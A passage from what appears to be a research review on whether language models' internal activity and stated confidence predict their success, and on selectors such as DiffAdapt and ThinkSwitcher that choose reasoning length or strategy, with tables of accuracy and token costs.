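The linear probe beats both text-based methods at every effort level, but it gets worse as the model reasons for longer. Some of what determines success may emerge only during the reasoning. The information may also become harder for a linear probe to read, since a more flexible probe scored 0.76 at high effort, but the flexible probe did much worse than the linear one on another measure.

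*Knowing Before Saying* (2025) likewise found that a model's internal activity predicts the success of its chain of thought better than a separate language model that reads only the text. Such results need careful interpretation because a probe can pick up surface cues. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) warns of this for probes that seem to detect how a model is reasoning.

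*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own activity predicts its success better than the activity of other models reading the same question. Over all the questions, a model's own activity gave little or no advantage. But the models were right and wrong on mostly the same questions, which could hide a real difference. Among questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activity was slightly more informative for factual questions but still gave no advantage in maths.

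*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found a similar result for judging finished answers. After fine-tuning, a Qwen model and a Llama model each predicted the other's correctness about as well as its own.

A selector can work without private knowledge of this kind. In Ashuach and colleagues' tests, the probes that read other models' activity were still trained on a record of the target model's right and wrong answers. Yue and colleagues' planner also relied on such a record for its solver, and the record has to be replaced whenever the solver changes.

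### Is it only difficulty?

Predicting success is much easier than predicting which strategy will do better. This partly supports the objection that all these predictions might just be estimates of how hard a problem is, and that difficulty alone might explain why trained selectors work.

Suppose two strategies have success rates of d + e and d − e on each problem, where d is how easy the problem is overall and e is half the first strategy's advantage over the second. If d and e are independent, with standard deviations across problems of 30 and 5 percentage points, then predicting from d alone explains 97% of the variation in each strategy's success rate (900/925). But d doesn't help predict which strategy will do better on a given problem. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* found a similar gap between predicting failure and predicting the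 best strategy, where the strategies were ways for several models to work together.

To decide how long to think, however, a selector may need little more than an estimate of difficulty. Suppose short reasoning solves 95% of easy problems, 40% of medium ones and 2% of hard ones, and long reasoning solves 98%, 80% and 5%. Long reasoning adds 40 points on medium problems but only 3 on easy or hard ones, so a selector that can estimate difficulty can reserve long reasoning for medium problems.

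In *DiffAdapt*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a selector on this principle. Their probe uses a model's activity to classify each problem as easy, normal or hard. Easy problems get a short token limit and normal ones get the full budget. Hard problems get half the budget, because the model will probably fail on them anyway. The paper reports token savings of up to 22.4% with similar or better accuracy. The probe was trained only on maths but also worked on science and general exam questions, which is some evidence that estimates of difficulty transfer.

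Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkSwitcher*, ran a reasoning model several times on each training problem with short and with long reasoning, and measured the success rate of each. They then trained a small network to predict the two rates separately from the model's internal representation of the question. ThinkSwitcher uses long reasoning when its predicted success rate is sufficiently higher than that of short reasoning.

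| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on seven maths benchmarks | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Always short reasoning | 46.0% | 1,079 |
| Always long reasoning | 64.6% | 7,617 |
| ThinkSwitcher | 62.8% | 5,405 |
| Random choice, same tokens on each benchmark | 58.7% | 5,405 |

(The last row is calculated from the scores and token counts for each benchmark.) The selector beats random choice by about four points. Recognising which benchmark a problem came from can't fully explain this gain, because the random baseline uses as many tokens as the selector on each benchmark. So the selector can predict, to some extent, which problems will benefit from long reasoning. It may do this by judging how difficult a problem is, and it was trained and tested only on maths problems.

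Difficulty can't explain every successful choice between different kinds of strategy. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic task, evaluation and inversion problems were about equally hard for the final model, yet it chose the suitable strategy for each. Yue and colleagues' planner for GPT-4o-mini used code far more often for number theory than for geometry, a gap probably too large for difficulty to explain. Difficulty may explain TATA's choices, because it used code on harder maths and not on simple word problems.

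These selectors may have learned to recognise types of problem, not to predict which strategy will work better on each individual problem. The selector of Ghoshal and colleagues had a good chance of predicting this, because it used the solver's internal activity on each problem, but it never beat the best fixed instruction.

A cleaner test would use pairs of problems of the same type and overall difficulty. On one problem, strategy A might succeed 80% of the time and B 20%, and on the other the rates would be reversed. A selector that relied on difficulty alone would pick the better strategy only half the time.

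### Stating a prediction and acting on it

Fine-tuning can teach a model to report how likely its answers are to be correct. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled a model's answers to each training question and measured how often those answers agreed. They converted this agreement into a confidence level that matched the model's accuracy, and trained the model to state that level with its answer. In a second task, the model had to pick which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, before answering either.

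GPT-4.1-mini was trained on general knowledge, school maths and trivia, then tested in new domains. The table shows how well its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on the same scale as AUROC.

| New domain | Before training | Trained to rate one answer | Trained to compare two questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
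| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Learning to rate answers carried over modestly to new subjects. Learning to compare questions did not improve the ratings, and learning to rate answers did not reliably improve the comparisons. Training on both tasks produced GPT-4.1-mini's best ratings and improved Llama-3.1-70B's ratings, but made Llama's comparisons worse.

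Choosing a strategy requires a third skill, comparing two ways of answering the same question. The first two skills transferred poorly to each other, so training a model to state its confidence won't necessarily make it better at choosing strategies.

The training probably taught the model to report information it already had. The confidence targets came from the model's own answers, and its accuracy did not change significantly. On school maths, its stated confidence was almost useless before training (0.53) and fairly informative afterwards (0.76). The results of Lugoloobi and colleagues support this explanation, since their probes detected predictive information in models that had not been trained to predict their own success. But some of the improvement could come from the model learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

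A model can have this information without acting on it. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. The probe's predictions tracked the model's own success better than human difficulty did. The model could have saved tokens on the hard problems it reliably solved by using that information to set the length of its reasoning.

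An outside program can act on the prediction instead. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to one of two smaller models or to GPT-OSS at one of its three effort levels, choosing the option with the highest predicted success after subtracting a penalty for cost. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS at high effort at about 70% lower cost. On GSM8K, one of the smaller models was as accurate as GPT-OSS at high effort, so the program could save money by always using that model, without choosing for each problem.

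A prediction made before starting a reasoning problem may always be limited. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that people can often tell at once whether they know a fact, but may have to start on a reasoning problem to find out whether they can solve it. Its models were trained only on trivia, but still improved somewhat at judging their own knowledge on school science questions.

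*CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. In tests outside its maths training data, a 7B model's confidence was about five points higher on average after reasoning when its answer was correct. A model that can change strategy partway through a problem could use this later information, which isn't available to a selector that chooses once at the start.
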